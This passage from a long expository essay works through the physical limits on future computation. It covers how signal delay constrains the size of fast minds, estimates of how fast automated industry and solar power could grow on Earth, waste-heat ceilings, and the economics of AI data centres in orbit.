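where the tolerated delay is in subjective seconds. The futurist Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, noted that a human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and concluded that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. That corresponds to a one-way delay of a tenth of a second. With the same tolerance, a mind sped up a millionfold could be about 30 metres wide, and one sped up a billionfold about three centimetres.

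The formula also works for slow minds. The distance from the Earth to the Sun is 5,000 times 30,000 kilometres, so a mind that wide would have to think about 5,000 times slower than a person. A thought that takes a person one second would take that mind 83 minutes.

Other writers set different limits on delay. In *The Age of Em*, a study of a society of emulated human brains, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) wants replies to arrive within a person's reaction time. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would therefore have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Bostrom asks for a round trip of under ten milliseconds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, so a biological brain would have to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres to meet this standard. An electronic one whose signals moved at 70 percent of light speed, as they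 do in optical fibre, could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, a ball about 1,050 kilometres across. A mind running at human speed could therefore be far larger than any brain, and delay would force it to be small only if it used its hardware to think faster.

A very fast mind has to be small, which limits how much computing it can put into each thought. If engineers can pack a fixed number of operations per second into each cubic metre, a mind that runs ten times slower can be ten times as wide and have 1,000 times the volume. Each of its subjective seconds also lasts ten times as long, so it can perform 10,000 times as many operations in each one. A very fast mind can therefore become more capable at the same speed only through better software or denser hardware. This is the sound part of the case for growing inward. Heat is an obstacle, because a human brain uses about 20 watts, and a version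 that ran a billion times faster with the same energy per thought would release 20 gigawatts in a three-centimetre ball.

Signal delay already affects computing. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) models a supercomputer as a uniform block and finds that the speed of light would soon limit even machines orders of magnitude denser than today's on two common kinds of calculation, the fast Fourier transform and the conjugate gradient method, because both need distant processors to keep exchanging results. Henson describes trading firms that hollowed out buildings in Lower Manhattan to be closer to the city's main internet connection, because they lost trades when they were a few microseconds behind.

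How much delay matters depends on the task. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, contrasts adding up a list of numbers with calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another. Many processors can share the addition by summing the numbers in pairs, then summing those totals in pairs, and so on, reducing a trillion numbers to one in 40 rounds. Even if every round had to send a signal from the Earth to the Sun, the delays would total less than six hours. The three-body calculation needs each step's result before it can begin the next, so spreading it out only slows it down. A mind that mostly explores separate possibilities and compares them at the end could be much larger than one that needs all its parts for every thought.

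### Sandberg's planet-sized computers

Sandberg's 1999 study asked what a computer the size of a planet or larger could be like, and measured delay with a single ratio:

**S = length ÷ (signal speed × cycle time)**

S is the number of steps that one part can complete while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and its cycle time is about a millisecond, so its S is about 1. The internet, measured against the same neural cycle, has an S of about 3. Microprocessors in 1999 had an S well below 1, so their parts rarely had to wait for signals.

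His first design, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. This is close to the maximum size, since he calculated that a diamond sphere would start to collapse at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Halving the density would double the possible radius and quadruple the mass, but signals would take longer to cross it.

Zeus is a ball of processing nodes, each 0.3 millimetres wide, that switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Light crosses a node in one switching time, so each node works as a unit with an S of 1. But a signal between distant nodes takes about 0.04 seconds, long enough for a node to switch 40 billion times. The whole ball could still form a single thought about as fast as a person can.

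In Sandberg's design for a planet-sized mind, wiring takes up nearly all the space. Each node has about 100 links, and although only one in a hundred of them is long-distance, the links fill about 2,200 times the volume of the nodes. Sandberg therefore put the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface, where they are also easiest to cool, and filled the interior with connections.

Uranos, the second design, is a swarm of machines around a star, as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. By Sandberg's figures, it could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus, which can shed little heat because he keeps it at 4 kelvin. The average delay between Uranos's parts is 660 seconds, and its S is nearly 10¹⁵, so the design grows outward at the expense of unity. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on the search for computers of this kind, suggests that delay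 may matter more than total power in determining whether such a system is one intelligence or a loose federation.

Shrinking the machine does not necessarily help. Sandberg's third design, Chronos, is a ball of quark matter only 100 kilometres in radius, but its parts switch so fast that its S is about 3 × 10²⁰, far higher than that of the swarm. Chronos could not exist as described, because its mass of about 250,000 Suns would form a black hole at any radius below some 740,000 kilometres, and no rotation could hold it up at 100 kilometres. But the point about speed does not depend on Chronos. If a machine's parts speed up by the same factor as the machine shrinks, they are no closer together in subjective terms.

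Sandberg suggested that a large mind could cope with signal delay by being organized as a hierarchy. In the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, while slower systems regulate them. Conscious awareness can lag behind by several hundred milliseconds, yet people experience themselves as unified and as acting in real time. He conjectured that minds with more such levels could be much larger than a brain without losing their unity at the top. Nobody has shown that this works over billions of cycles of delay, and even if it does, the top level would be slow.

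Reversible computing favours the same arrangement, because it saves energy by running slowly. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers a very hot computer that cools only from its surface and can have a radius of at most 470 metres. Running it at 3 percent of full speed cuts its heat per cubic metre a thousandfold and allows a radius of 470 kilometres. But the largest group of parts that can stay in step becomes only about 30 times wider, so the larger machine contains more of these groups and is less unified.

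### Why more bandwidth does not remove the delay

A fast mind experiences longer delays and lower bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second. At a millionfold speed-up, a connection that carries ten gigabits per second delivers only ten kilobits per subjective second. Engineers can add bandwidth by laying more cables or building larger transmitters, but they cannot shorten the delay below the time light needs to travel the distance.

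Physics leaves a great deal of room for bandwidth. Sandberg's 2018 paper gives the ceiling for a transmitter and a receiver of area A square metres each, a distance d metres apart, with P watts of power:

**bits per second = 1.1 × 10²¹ × √(A/d) × P^(3/4)**

Two dishes of one square kilometre each, as far apart as the Earth and the Sun and using a gigawatt, could in theory exchange about 10²⁵ bits per second. Even at a tiny fraction of this rate, a real link could carry enormous archives, but each bit would still take about eight minutes to arrive. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* notes that launching data on a physical medium can be faster and use less energy than sending it by radio or light, so a civilisation might do better to move large archives that way.

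Widely separated minds could therefore share nearly everything they know, as long as none of them needed it immediately. They could not hold a rapid conversation or reach a joint decision within a few of their own cycles.

### Whether a fast mind would wait

The limits on one mind would lead to a lack of interest in space only if fast minds were impatient. Eight million subjective years is a long wait for news from the nearest star, but the same mind might also live a million times longer in its own terms. Impatience varies between minds and doesn't follow from a high clock rate. A mind that wants to gain matter and energy would judge a journey by how much it brings back, how much it uses and how likely it is to succeed.

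Impatience would discourage inward growth as well as expansion into space. Suppose a mind running a million times faster than a person cares one percent less about an event for each subjective year of delay. It would place almost no value on a starship that arrives in decades, or on a chip factory that takes two years to build, which is two million subjective years. Even if engineers could produce a new generation of chips in eight hours, a mind running a billion times faster than a person would wait more than 900,000 subjective years for it. Any fast mind that improves its own hardware must already tolerate very long subjective waits.

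A fast mind also need not experience the whole delay, because software can pause or move to slower hardware. At a thousandth of human speed, the 8.5 years before a reply arrives from the nearest star would feel like three days. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulated mind to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, so running slowly during the wait would also be cheap. The mind could instead do other things while it waits. Henson cites Magellan's expedition, which was out of touch for three years, as an example of a long delay, and one reader replied that Magellan's backers did not sit idle until the ship came home.

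Slowing down is risky if rivals keep running fast. A mind that paused for several years could resume to find its assets gone or its skills obsolete. It could leave fast deputies in charge if it trusted them.

Hanson nevertheless expects slow transport to strongly discourage space travel among emulations running at 1,000 times human speed. His forecast is for an economy that doubles every few weeks, where a long voyage ties up resources that could have multiplied at home, a loss that even a patient mind would face.

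### Delay, culture and central control

Delay could also divide a society. When messages took months to cross a continent, languages and customs changed locally faster than news of the changes could spread, and cultures drifted apart. The telegraph and the internet reversed much of this. If minds speed up while signals don't, messages will again be slow relative to the pace of cultural change, and communities that had been in close contact could grow foreign to each other.

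Henson calculated that if people find conversation awkward once a reply takes more than two subjective seconds, minds sped up a millionfold must live within 300 metres of each other. He imagined them as ten-centimetre cubes in a single layer on a sphere 300 metres across, deep in the ocean, where cold water could carry off the heat. The sphere would hold about 28 million minds, each using 20 kilowatts, assuming hardware a thousand times more efficient than a brain. Every tenfold gain in speed would cut the population a hundredfold, so a community running at 100 million times human speed would have 2,800 members.

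In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson rejected the inference that limits on conversation also limit the size of a culture. Past societies held together although messages took weeks, and the modern world has many cultures although almost anyone can call anyone else. City size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour than on how fast they can exchange messages. Hanson also doubted Henson's reason for expecting such high speeds, that minds would race to think faster to impress potential mates. Emulations reproduce by copying, and running a million times faster should cost about a million times more.

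History supports Hanson for a society on Earth at a millionfold speed-up. A reply from the other side of the planet would take a day and a half of subjective time, faster than the couriers of any ancient empire could manage. At a billionfold speed-up it would take four years, longer than Magellan's voyage. Across the distance from the Earth to the Sun, even a millionfold speed-up makes each exchange last 32 years. How united such a society could stay depends on how fast its members choose to run.

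Sandberg's 2018 paper gives a more exact condition for central control. An empire fails if a rebellious province can raise an army before news reaches the capital and troops arrive. Faster local computing shortens the time a province needs to raise an army but not the signal delay, so it strengthens the case for governors who can act without asking the capital, but also makes it easier for them to break away.

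*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) connects the problem to a 1985 theorem about computers that must agree on a decision. If messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may fail, no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement in finite time, because the others cannot tell a failed computer from a slow one. A civilisation that knew the longest possible delay could avoid this result, but it would have to wait at least that long before its parts could act together.

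These problems limit central command more than they limit a common purpose. Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one goal, which would avoid many of the disputes that divide human groups. Its members could follow the same policy for centuries without consulting each other, if their goals stayed fixed as they learned and changed. Delay prevents a single ruler from reacting quickly to events everywhere, but a singleton, a decision-making power that no rival can defy, could still span a large volume by ruling slowly through reliable local deputies.

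### Many small minds can fill a large volume

The delay argument does not limit the number of minds, because separate minds do not need to think together. Tim Freeman, a reader of Henson's article, objected that communities do not need to be organised together to grow. He argued that if each community founds more than one new community that does the same, they can fill the universe with computers, though he expected the result to be "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

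A large society can operate more slowly than its members. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg describes a civilisation in layers, with fast individuals at the bottom and larger, slower institutions above them. The outside universe might seem frozen to an individual but could move at a convenient speed for the civilisation as a whole. Such institutions could plan projects that outlast any member's attention, including space voyages.

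The size of the population then depends on power and efficiency. Each of Henson's ocean communities would use about 570 gigawatts. One percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would power 3,000 of them, with 85 billion minds in total, even if each community governed itself.

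## How soon automated industry would fill the Earth

Outward growth would begin on Earth, where the mines, factories and power lines already are. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts (18 × 10¹² watts) of power. If robots could do all the work of production, industry could increase this several hundredfold before solar panels covered all the land. Estimates of how long this would take range from half a year to about two decades, depending mostly on how quickly factories can build more factories.

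### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once robots and factories can build more of themselves. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect it to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. Data for training AI on office work is plentiful, but data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but building millions of robots would take years.

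They divide the explosion into three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time.
2. Robots replace the workers. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as a whole group of factories can make every part that the group needs.
3. Very small machines build a wide range of structures. This stage is nanotechnology, and it would be fast because small objects take less time to build.

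The first stage brings a one-time gain of about tenfold. Workers become twice as productive, firms are run three times as well, and the manual workforce doubles as people move out of office jobs that AI has taken over.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One of their methods compares output with capital. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they own, though better management by AI might shorten this. The other method calculates how soon a robot would earn back its price. A $100,000 humanoid that works day and night does work worth about $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. New factories take longer to build, which raises the estimate to about a year. Both methods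 are rough, and the appendix ends with a looser figure of "a few years".

They think later doublings could be much faster, because some living things already double quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman adds duckweed, which doubles in a couple of days. The interviewer objected that larger and more complex organisms breed more slowly. Shulman answered that this is partly because wild animals have to find their food, and that well-fed farm chickens reach an enormous size in six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that these cases prove physical things can double quickly, but calls them weak evidence about machines.

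Davidson and Hadshar also base estimates on past experience that, in most industries, costs halve after production doubles one to five times. They count about 30 doublings between today's fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and the 10¹⁴ that five percent of the Earth's sunlight could run. Over those doublings, the doubling time falls to a few hours in their middle estimate and below a second in their most optimistic one, which mainly shows that such curves cannot be extended this far. The world's power supply could double only eight or nine times on land. If its doubling time began at a year and halved after every three doublings, it would end at about seven weeks.

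### How fast existing industry could copy itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, started from industrial statistics instead of animals. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of US steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

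Binder took the US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and added the machines and buildings that each industry needs and how fast they wear out. He then replaced human wages with the cost of robots and computing. If owners reinvest everything, each industry's output has three uses:

**output = inputs to other industries + replacement of worn-out capital + g × existing capital**

Here g is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest g that all industries can sustain together, and the mix of industries that achieves it. Suppose there is a single industry, and each dollar of its yearly output requires 50 cents of inputs, 10 cents to replace worn-out capital, and a capital stock worth 50 cents. Reinvesting the remaining 40 cents would enlarge the capital by 80 percent a year, which doubles it in about ten months if growth is continuous.

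For the real tables, Binder assumed costlier mining, a one-month delay for equipment and a six-month delay for buildings. The economy then doubles in 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. Spending part of the output on consumption, at a rate taken from a standard model of saving, lengthens these doubling times to 2.2 and 1.2 years respectively. The cost of the robots matters little, because a $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks of continuous work.

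A real economy would start more slowly because it makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. He also finds that giving up fossil fuels at today's costs would make the later doubling time closer to two years than one.

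These figures assume the production methods of 2017, which firms chose to save on human labour. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* lets firms choose again from all methods that exist or once existed. They no longer need offices, and they can build cheap machines that wear out soon, since a machine designed to last 30 years is wasteful if the economy doubles every year. They can also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed many more people than a modern one but used less capital per tonne. The extra labour matters less when robots do the work. Binder's central estimate for such an economy is a doubling every four to eight months. An engineer who commented on the post had estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for a self-copying machine shop, mostly because its machines would be five times smaller and so work faster.

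Delays become more important as growth speeds up. If capital would grow at a rate p without delays, and new capital takes a time L to start working, the actual growth rate g satisfies

**g = p × e^(−gL)**

With p at 2 per year and a delay of six months, g is 1.13 per year. The delay raises the doubling time from about four months to seven. Making the capital ten times as productive would then raise growth only about threefold, because each factory would still take half a year to build. Even with that improvement, the economy could not double every few weeks.

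### A solar grid that repays its energy in ten days

Power supply is the slowest part of an electrified economy to reproduce. A power source's energy payback time is how long it must run to generate the energy used to build it. For the silicon panels in today's large solar farms, this is about a year. Binder then designed a grid to make the payback time as short as possible, using known physics and some technology that nobody has yet deployed at scale.

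The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots unroll it on the ground and staple it down. Two layers of perovskite, a cheap light-absorbing crystal, each half a micrometre thick, turn sunlight into electricity. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. Every part has to last one year instead of the usual 25. The whole system takes about 900,000 joules to build for each watt it delivers, so

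**energy payback time = 900,000 joules ÷ 1 watt = 900,000 seconds, or about 10 days**

Cables, converters and pylons account for nearly two-thirds of that energy, and panels for a sixth. Even if making every material took only the minimum energy chemistry allows, payback would take more than three days.

If energy to build the grid were the only constraint, a ten-day payback would allow power to double every seven days. But factories also take energy to build. A smelter that runs for years spreads its building energy over all the metal it makes. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only weeks old and have made little metal so far. Binder's estimate of both costs gives

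**1 = 10.4g + 154g²**

where g is growth per day. The first term is the share of power that goes directly into new grid, and the second is the share that goes into factories. The solution is 0.054 per day, a doubling every 13 days, with about 44 percent of the power going into factories. Time to build the factories raises this to 16 days. Delays in transport and handling could stretch it to about a month, as could the use of factories as capital-heavy as today's.

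The weakest parts of the design are the battery's catalyst and the plastic panels. The catalyst has to last a year, but laboratories have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. An ordinary catalyst would cut the battery's efficiency from about 55 to 50 percent, which would not change the result much. The panels would also have to survive a year of weather. A larger uncertainty is whether everything else the economy needs could keep up, since the estimate covers only power supply.

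### Eight doublings to cover the land

At a sunny site the ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder's panels would deliver about 40 of these after losses. The Earth has 149 million square kilometres of land, so

**1.49 × 10¹⁴ square metres × 40 watts = 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 6,000 terawatts**

The 6,000-terawatt estimate is somewhat generous, since it treats Antarctica and rainy coasts as sunny sites, and storing power for the night would lower it by about a quarter. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts is a 333-fold increase, or 8.4 doublings, and an error of a factor of two in the estimate would change that by only one doubling.

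| Production methods | Doubling time | Time from 18 to 6,000 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, without fossil fuels | 2 years | 17 years |
| Today's | 1 year | 8.4 years |
| Existing methods suited to robots | 6 months | 4.2 years |
| Minimal solar grid | 3 weeks | 25 weeks |

The table assumes growth runs at full speed from the start. If the first two doublings take six years, as Binder expects for electricity, and each later one takes a year, the land fills in about 12 years instead of eight. Covering all the oceans with floating panels would allow fewer than two more doublings.

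Computers could gain more than this from local growth because they start with a small share of the power supply. If their share rose from one percent to nearly all of it, that would add 6.6 doublings, for a total of 15. The most optimistic of the earlier estimates for chip efficiency gives about the same number, so local outward growth and inward growth could multiply computation by similar amounts.

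### Minerals, chips and the last human tasks

Several materials would run short before the land did. At 100 terawatts, Binder's grid would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. At 1,000 terawatts, it would also need more tin than known reserves contain. Covering all the land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, over three times the known resources. Each shortage has a possible remedy. Seawater contains iodine, other perovskites might not need caesium, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

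Poorer ores also take more work to mine. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, miners would dig copper ore with about 0.15 percent metal, down from 0.5 percent now, and would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock crystals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder concludes that depletion hardly slows growth, because mining is only about one percent of output. This is convincing for the first three doublings, but the ore-by-ore estimates stop at a tenfold economy, and five more doublings remain before the land is full.

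Complex products may be a more serious obstacle. Binder grants that robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains, could hold growth back more than energy does. In a discussion of Part 1, one reader expected chip production to become the bottleneck, perhaps after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so the economy can make up for slow construction by starting more chip plants early, but he had not studied the question in detail.

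His reply works if the economy doubles every year. Builders of a chip plant that takes a year to finish would then have to plan for an economy twice its present size, but if the economy doubled every three weeks, they would have to plan for one about 170,000 times larger. The expansion to 6,000 terawatts would be over before the first such plant opened. Doubling every few weeks therefore requires either much faster ways to build chip plants or robots that need only the chips existing plants produce.

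Tasks that only humans can do would also slow growth. Binder argues that if one task in 20 could not be automated, workers from the other 19 could move into it, and output could still grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, about half as many as it would take to reach the land ceiling. Economists disagree about how much such tasks matter. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if research stayed in human hands. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue from the history of US industries that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, would moderate an explosion. Both findings can be true, because the first assumes full automation and the second concerns an economy that has not reached it.

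### From a possible growth rate to a likely one

Binder's models calculate the highest growth rate that a fully automated economy could sustain, not the probability that anyone will build one. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, argues that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about its likelihood. Binder partly agrees, since he describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that full automation will not happen, and accepts that it may be right. Estimates of the likelihood are only judgements. In 2023, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

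Technology that nobody has designed is even harder to forecast. In an essay, Epoch AI observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular inventions are. A claim that AI would produce nanotechnology within two years depends on both. Epoch AI recommends choosing one technology, stating what the AI systems can do, and estimating the time or resources they would need to develop it. It could name only one public example of this approach, Binder's solar grid. The criticism applies more strongly to forecasts of faster growth. Annual doubling needs capable robots but otherwise uses existing machines. Doubling in a few weeks needs a new power system and faster factories, and doubling in days needs inventions that no one can yet describe in detail.

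Governments could also refuse to let automated industry expand. Binder and Shulman both doubt that many would do so for long, because one permissive country could grow rich and strong while the others waited. Shulman gives the United Arab Emirates as an example of a state that attracts industry with favourable rules. But the Emirates cover only about 84,000 square kilometres, and covering all of that land with solar panels would deliver about 3 terawatts, a sixth of what the world uses now. To go much further, the builders would need other countries' land or the open ocean, which Shulman notes belongs to no state. One permissive country could therefore start an industrial explosion, but to complete it on land, the builders would need the consent of most governments or the power to ignore them.

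### The waste-heat limit

Nuclear power needs little land, so it could in principle exceed the 6,000-terawatt ceiling, but the heat it produces would limit it. Shulman says that with too many nuclear plants on the Earth, "eventually the oceans would boil".

Warming becomes a problem long before that. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple model of the warming. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the whole surface. By the fourth-power law for radiated heat, a small percentage rise in temperature needs four times that percentage in extra heat. At an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, one degree is 0.35 percent, and

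**extra heat for one degree = 238 × 4 ÷ 288 = 3.3 watts per square metre**

Over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, this comes to about 1,700 terawatts. Humanity's present heat output is about a hundredth of that, which is why it hardly affects the climate. When Balbi and Lingam compared this simple model with detailed climate models for industrial regions, the detailed models gave 20 to 50 percent more warming. That would lower the heat needed for one degree of warming to between 1,100 and 1,400 terawatts.

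Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise stay in atomic nuclei, so all of it is extra heat. A plant that turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity releases 2.5 watts of heat for every watt of electricity it delivers. Plants that delivered 6,000 terawatts would release 15,000 terawatts of heat and warm the planet by about 8.5 degrees in the simple model.

Solar panels use energy that was already arriving, and most of it would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover:

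**extra heat = sunlight × (share the ground reflects − share the panel reflects)**

A solar panel that reflects 10 percent of sunlight, placed in a desert that reflects 30 percent, absorbs 40 watts per square metre more than the bare ground would, which is as much as it delivers in electricity. Over dark ground that also reflects 10 percent, the panel adds no heat. Panels that covered all the land and absorbed ten percentage points more sunlight than the ground beneath them would add about 3,000 terawatts of heat and cause about 1.8 degrees of warming. Solar power therefore has a heat limit too, though a much higher one than fusion.

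Shulman estimates that the Earth could sustain at most about 10,000 to 20,000 terawatts of power, or roughly five to ten percent of the sunlight that reaches it. That is more than a million watts for each person alive, enough to run 50,000 computers that each match a human brain in ability and power use. By the calculation above, nuclear plants that released that much heat would warm the planet by roughly 6 to 11 degrees, so only solar power could come close to his figure without extreme warming.

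Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by one percent a year, an Earth-like planet would stop being habitable within about 1,000 years. Energy use would double about 14 times in that period, and an economy that doubled every year would reach the same level in about 14 years. Cleaner technology that cut the heat from each unit of energy tenfold would allow just over three more doublings, which would delay the limit by just over three years. Further growth in power would then have to happen off the Earth. Shulman suggests moving computing there, because computers in orbit can send their results down as data and do not need people nearby.

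## Moving computation into orbit and around the Sun

Several companies plan to put AI computers in orbit but have so far flown only small tests. Whether the plans go ahead depends on how the cost compares with building on the ground. In the long run, space offers far more room for growth, because the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

### What companies have flown and planned

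In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched an NVIDIA H100, the first high-powered AI chip in orbit. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the chip had 100 times the computing power of anything previously operated in space. A month later Starcloud ran Google's language model Gemma in orbit and became the first to train a language model there.

The rocket company SpaceX plans a far larger satellite, AI1, which would supply an average of about 120 kilowatts for computing (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). It would be 20 metres tall and 70 metres across with its solar panels open (TechSpot, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite*). SpaceX's prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for such satellites, according to Fortune (2026), but in September the company's chief financial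 officer spoke of first launches in 2027. In December 2026 NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Rubin computers that it is designing with SpaceX for use in space.

In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator, the FCC, to launch up to a million satellites, which it called the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC granted the licence on 25 November. Canales (2026) points out in *Starmind* that the licence requires SpaceX to launch only one satellite by November 2033.

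A million AI1 satellites would use 120 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, so the full constellation would use about twice as much. Its power use would still have to double more than 51 times to match the Sun's output, the level that defines a Type II civilisation on Kardashev's scale.

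SpaceX and two other companies led by Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI, also announced a chip plant called Terafab in March 2026. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), the plant would make enough chips each year to use one terawatt of power, about 50 times what the world was producing, and about 80 percent of them would go to orbit. At that rate, it could supply all million satellites in eight weeks. Ivliev treats these figures as commercial ambitions that nobody has validated.

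Google's version, Project Suncatcher, would put the company's own AI chips on satellites that fly close together and exchange data by laser. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027 with the satellite company Planet.

### Sunlight and shadow

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. A sunny site on the ground receives about 200, averaged over day and night, so a panel in space that always faces the Sun collects nearly seven times as much energy. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* gives a factor of up to eight, which is correct for a slightly less sunny site.

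The advantage depends on the orbit. A satellite that circles over the boundary between day and night stays in sunlight almost all the time and needs few batteries. According to SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its reply to critics of the application, about half the satellites would be in orbits that can follow this boundary, and the other half in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator. At 700 kilometres up, satellites in the tilted orbits would spend between a quarter and just over a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Their panels would collect about five times as much energy as panels on the ground, but the satellites would need batteries or have to stop computing in the dark.

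### Cooling without air

By the fourth-power law for radiated heat, a black surface at 330 kelvin, or 57 degrees Celsius, gives off about 670 watts per square metre. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gets rid of twice that, so

**radiator area = 120,000 watts ÷ 1,345 watts per square metre ≈ 90 square metres**

This leaves out the heat that the radiator absorbs. If the radiator stands upright 600 kilometres above the Earth, infrared light from the ground adds about 120 watts per square metre, and the required area rises to 98 square metres. SpaceX could keep direct sunlight off the radiator by turning it edge-on to the Sun. If one face were in full sunlight and absorbed a fifth of it, the satellite would need about 126 square metres of radiator.

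Temperature affects the radiator's size more than either correction does. A radiator at 300 kelvin would have to be nearly 50 percent larger than one at 330 kelvin, while one at 360 kelvin could be 30 percent smaller, so chips that tolerate heat save weight.

Musk has called the debate about radiators "bizarre", and the small area a radiator needs is a reason to agree with him. Supplying 120 kilowatts would take about 400 square metres of solar panels that turn 22 percent of sunlight into electricity, over four times the area of the radiator. The harder engineering problem is carrying heat from densely packed chips to a radiator many metres away, with pumps and pipes that must run for years without maintenance.

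### What orbit would cost

Launch adds a cost that data centres on the ground do not have. Spread over the satellite's working life, it is

**launch cost per kilowatt-hour = price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt ÷ hours of operation**

Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* gives an example in which launching on Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, costs about $4,600 per kilogram. SpaceX's target for its new rocket, Starship, is $100 per kilogram.

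| Launch price per kilogram | At 10 kg per kilowatt | At 20 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $4,600 | $1.05 per kWh | $2.10 per kWh |
| $500 | 11 cents | 23 cents |
| $200 | 5 cents | 9 cents |
| $100 | 2 cents | 5 cents |

Ten kilograms per kilowatt is optimistic. Space Insider's example works out to 16 kilograms per AI chip, not counting solar panels and radiators, and each chip uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the server's power.

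Industrial electricity on the ground costs roughly 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so launch becomes competitive with the electricity it replaces at about $200 per kilogram. Google's researchers reached a similar result, according to Universe Today's *Google's Plan for Space-Based Computing*. They expect launch prices to fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Launching and operating a data centre in space could then cost about as much as powering one on Earth, though that comparison excludes the cost of building the satellite.

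Electricity is also a small part of the cost of computing. Space Insider puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 to $40,000. A kilowatt of power for five years, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,000, which is a tenth of the chip's price or less. Even free sunlight would therefore make computing only slightly cheaper.

Being unable to make repairs could easily cancel the saving. If 5 percent of the chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, the satellite loses about 12 percent of its potential computing over five years. For a $35,000 chip, that loss is worth about $4,000, which is more than the chip's entire electricity bill on the ground. Radiation seems to be a smaller worry than ordinary breakdowns. When Google exposed its chips to radiation, the memory was the most sensitive part, and it began to malfunction at 2,000 rads. The expected dose behind shielding is 750 rads over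 five years.

Canales reviewed four independent cost models, in which computing costs from about one and a half to more than three times as much in orbit as on the ground. Canales once worked for Viasat, a satellite operator that opposed SpaceX's licence. SpaceX told investors that orbital computing might never become commercially viable, although the Irish broadcaster RTÉ notes that US law requires such warnings, which protect companies from lawsuits. In NVIDIA's announcement, Musk predicted that space will be "the most economically compelling place to put compute".

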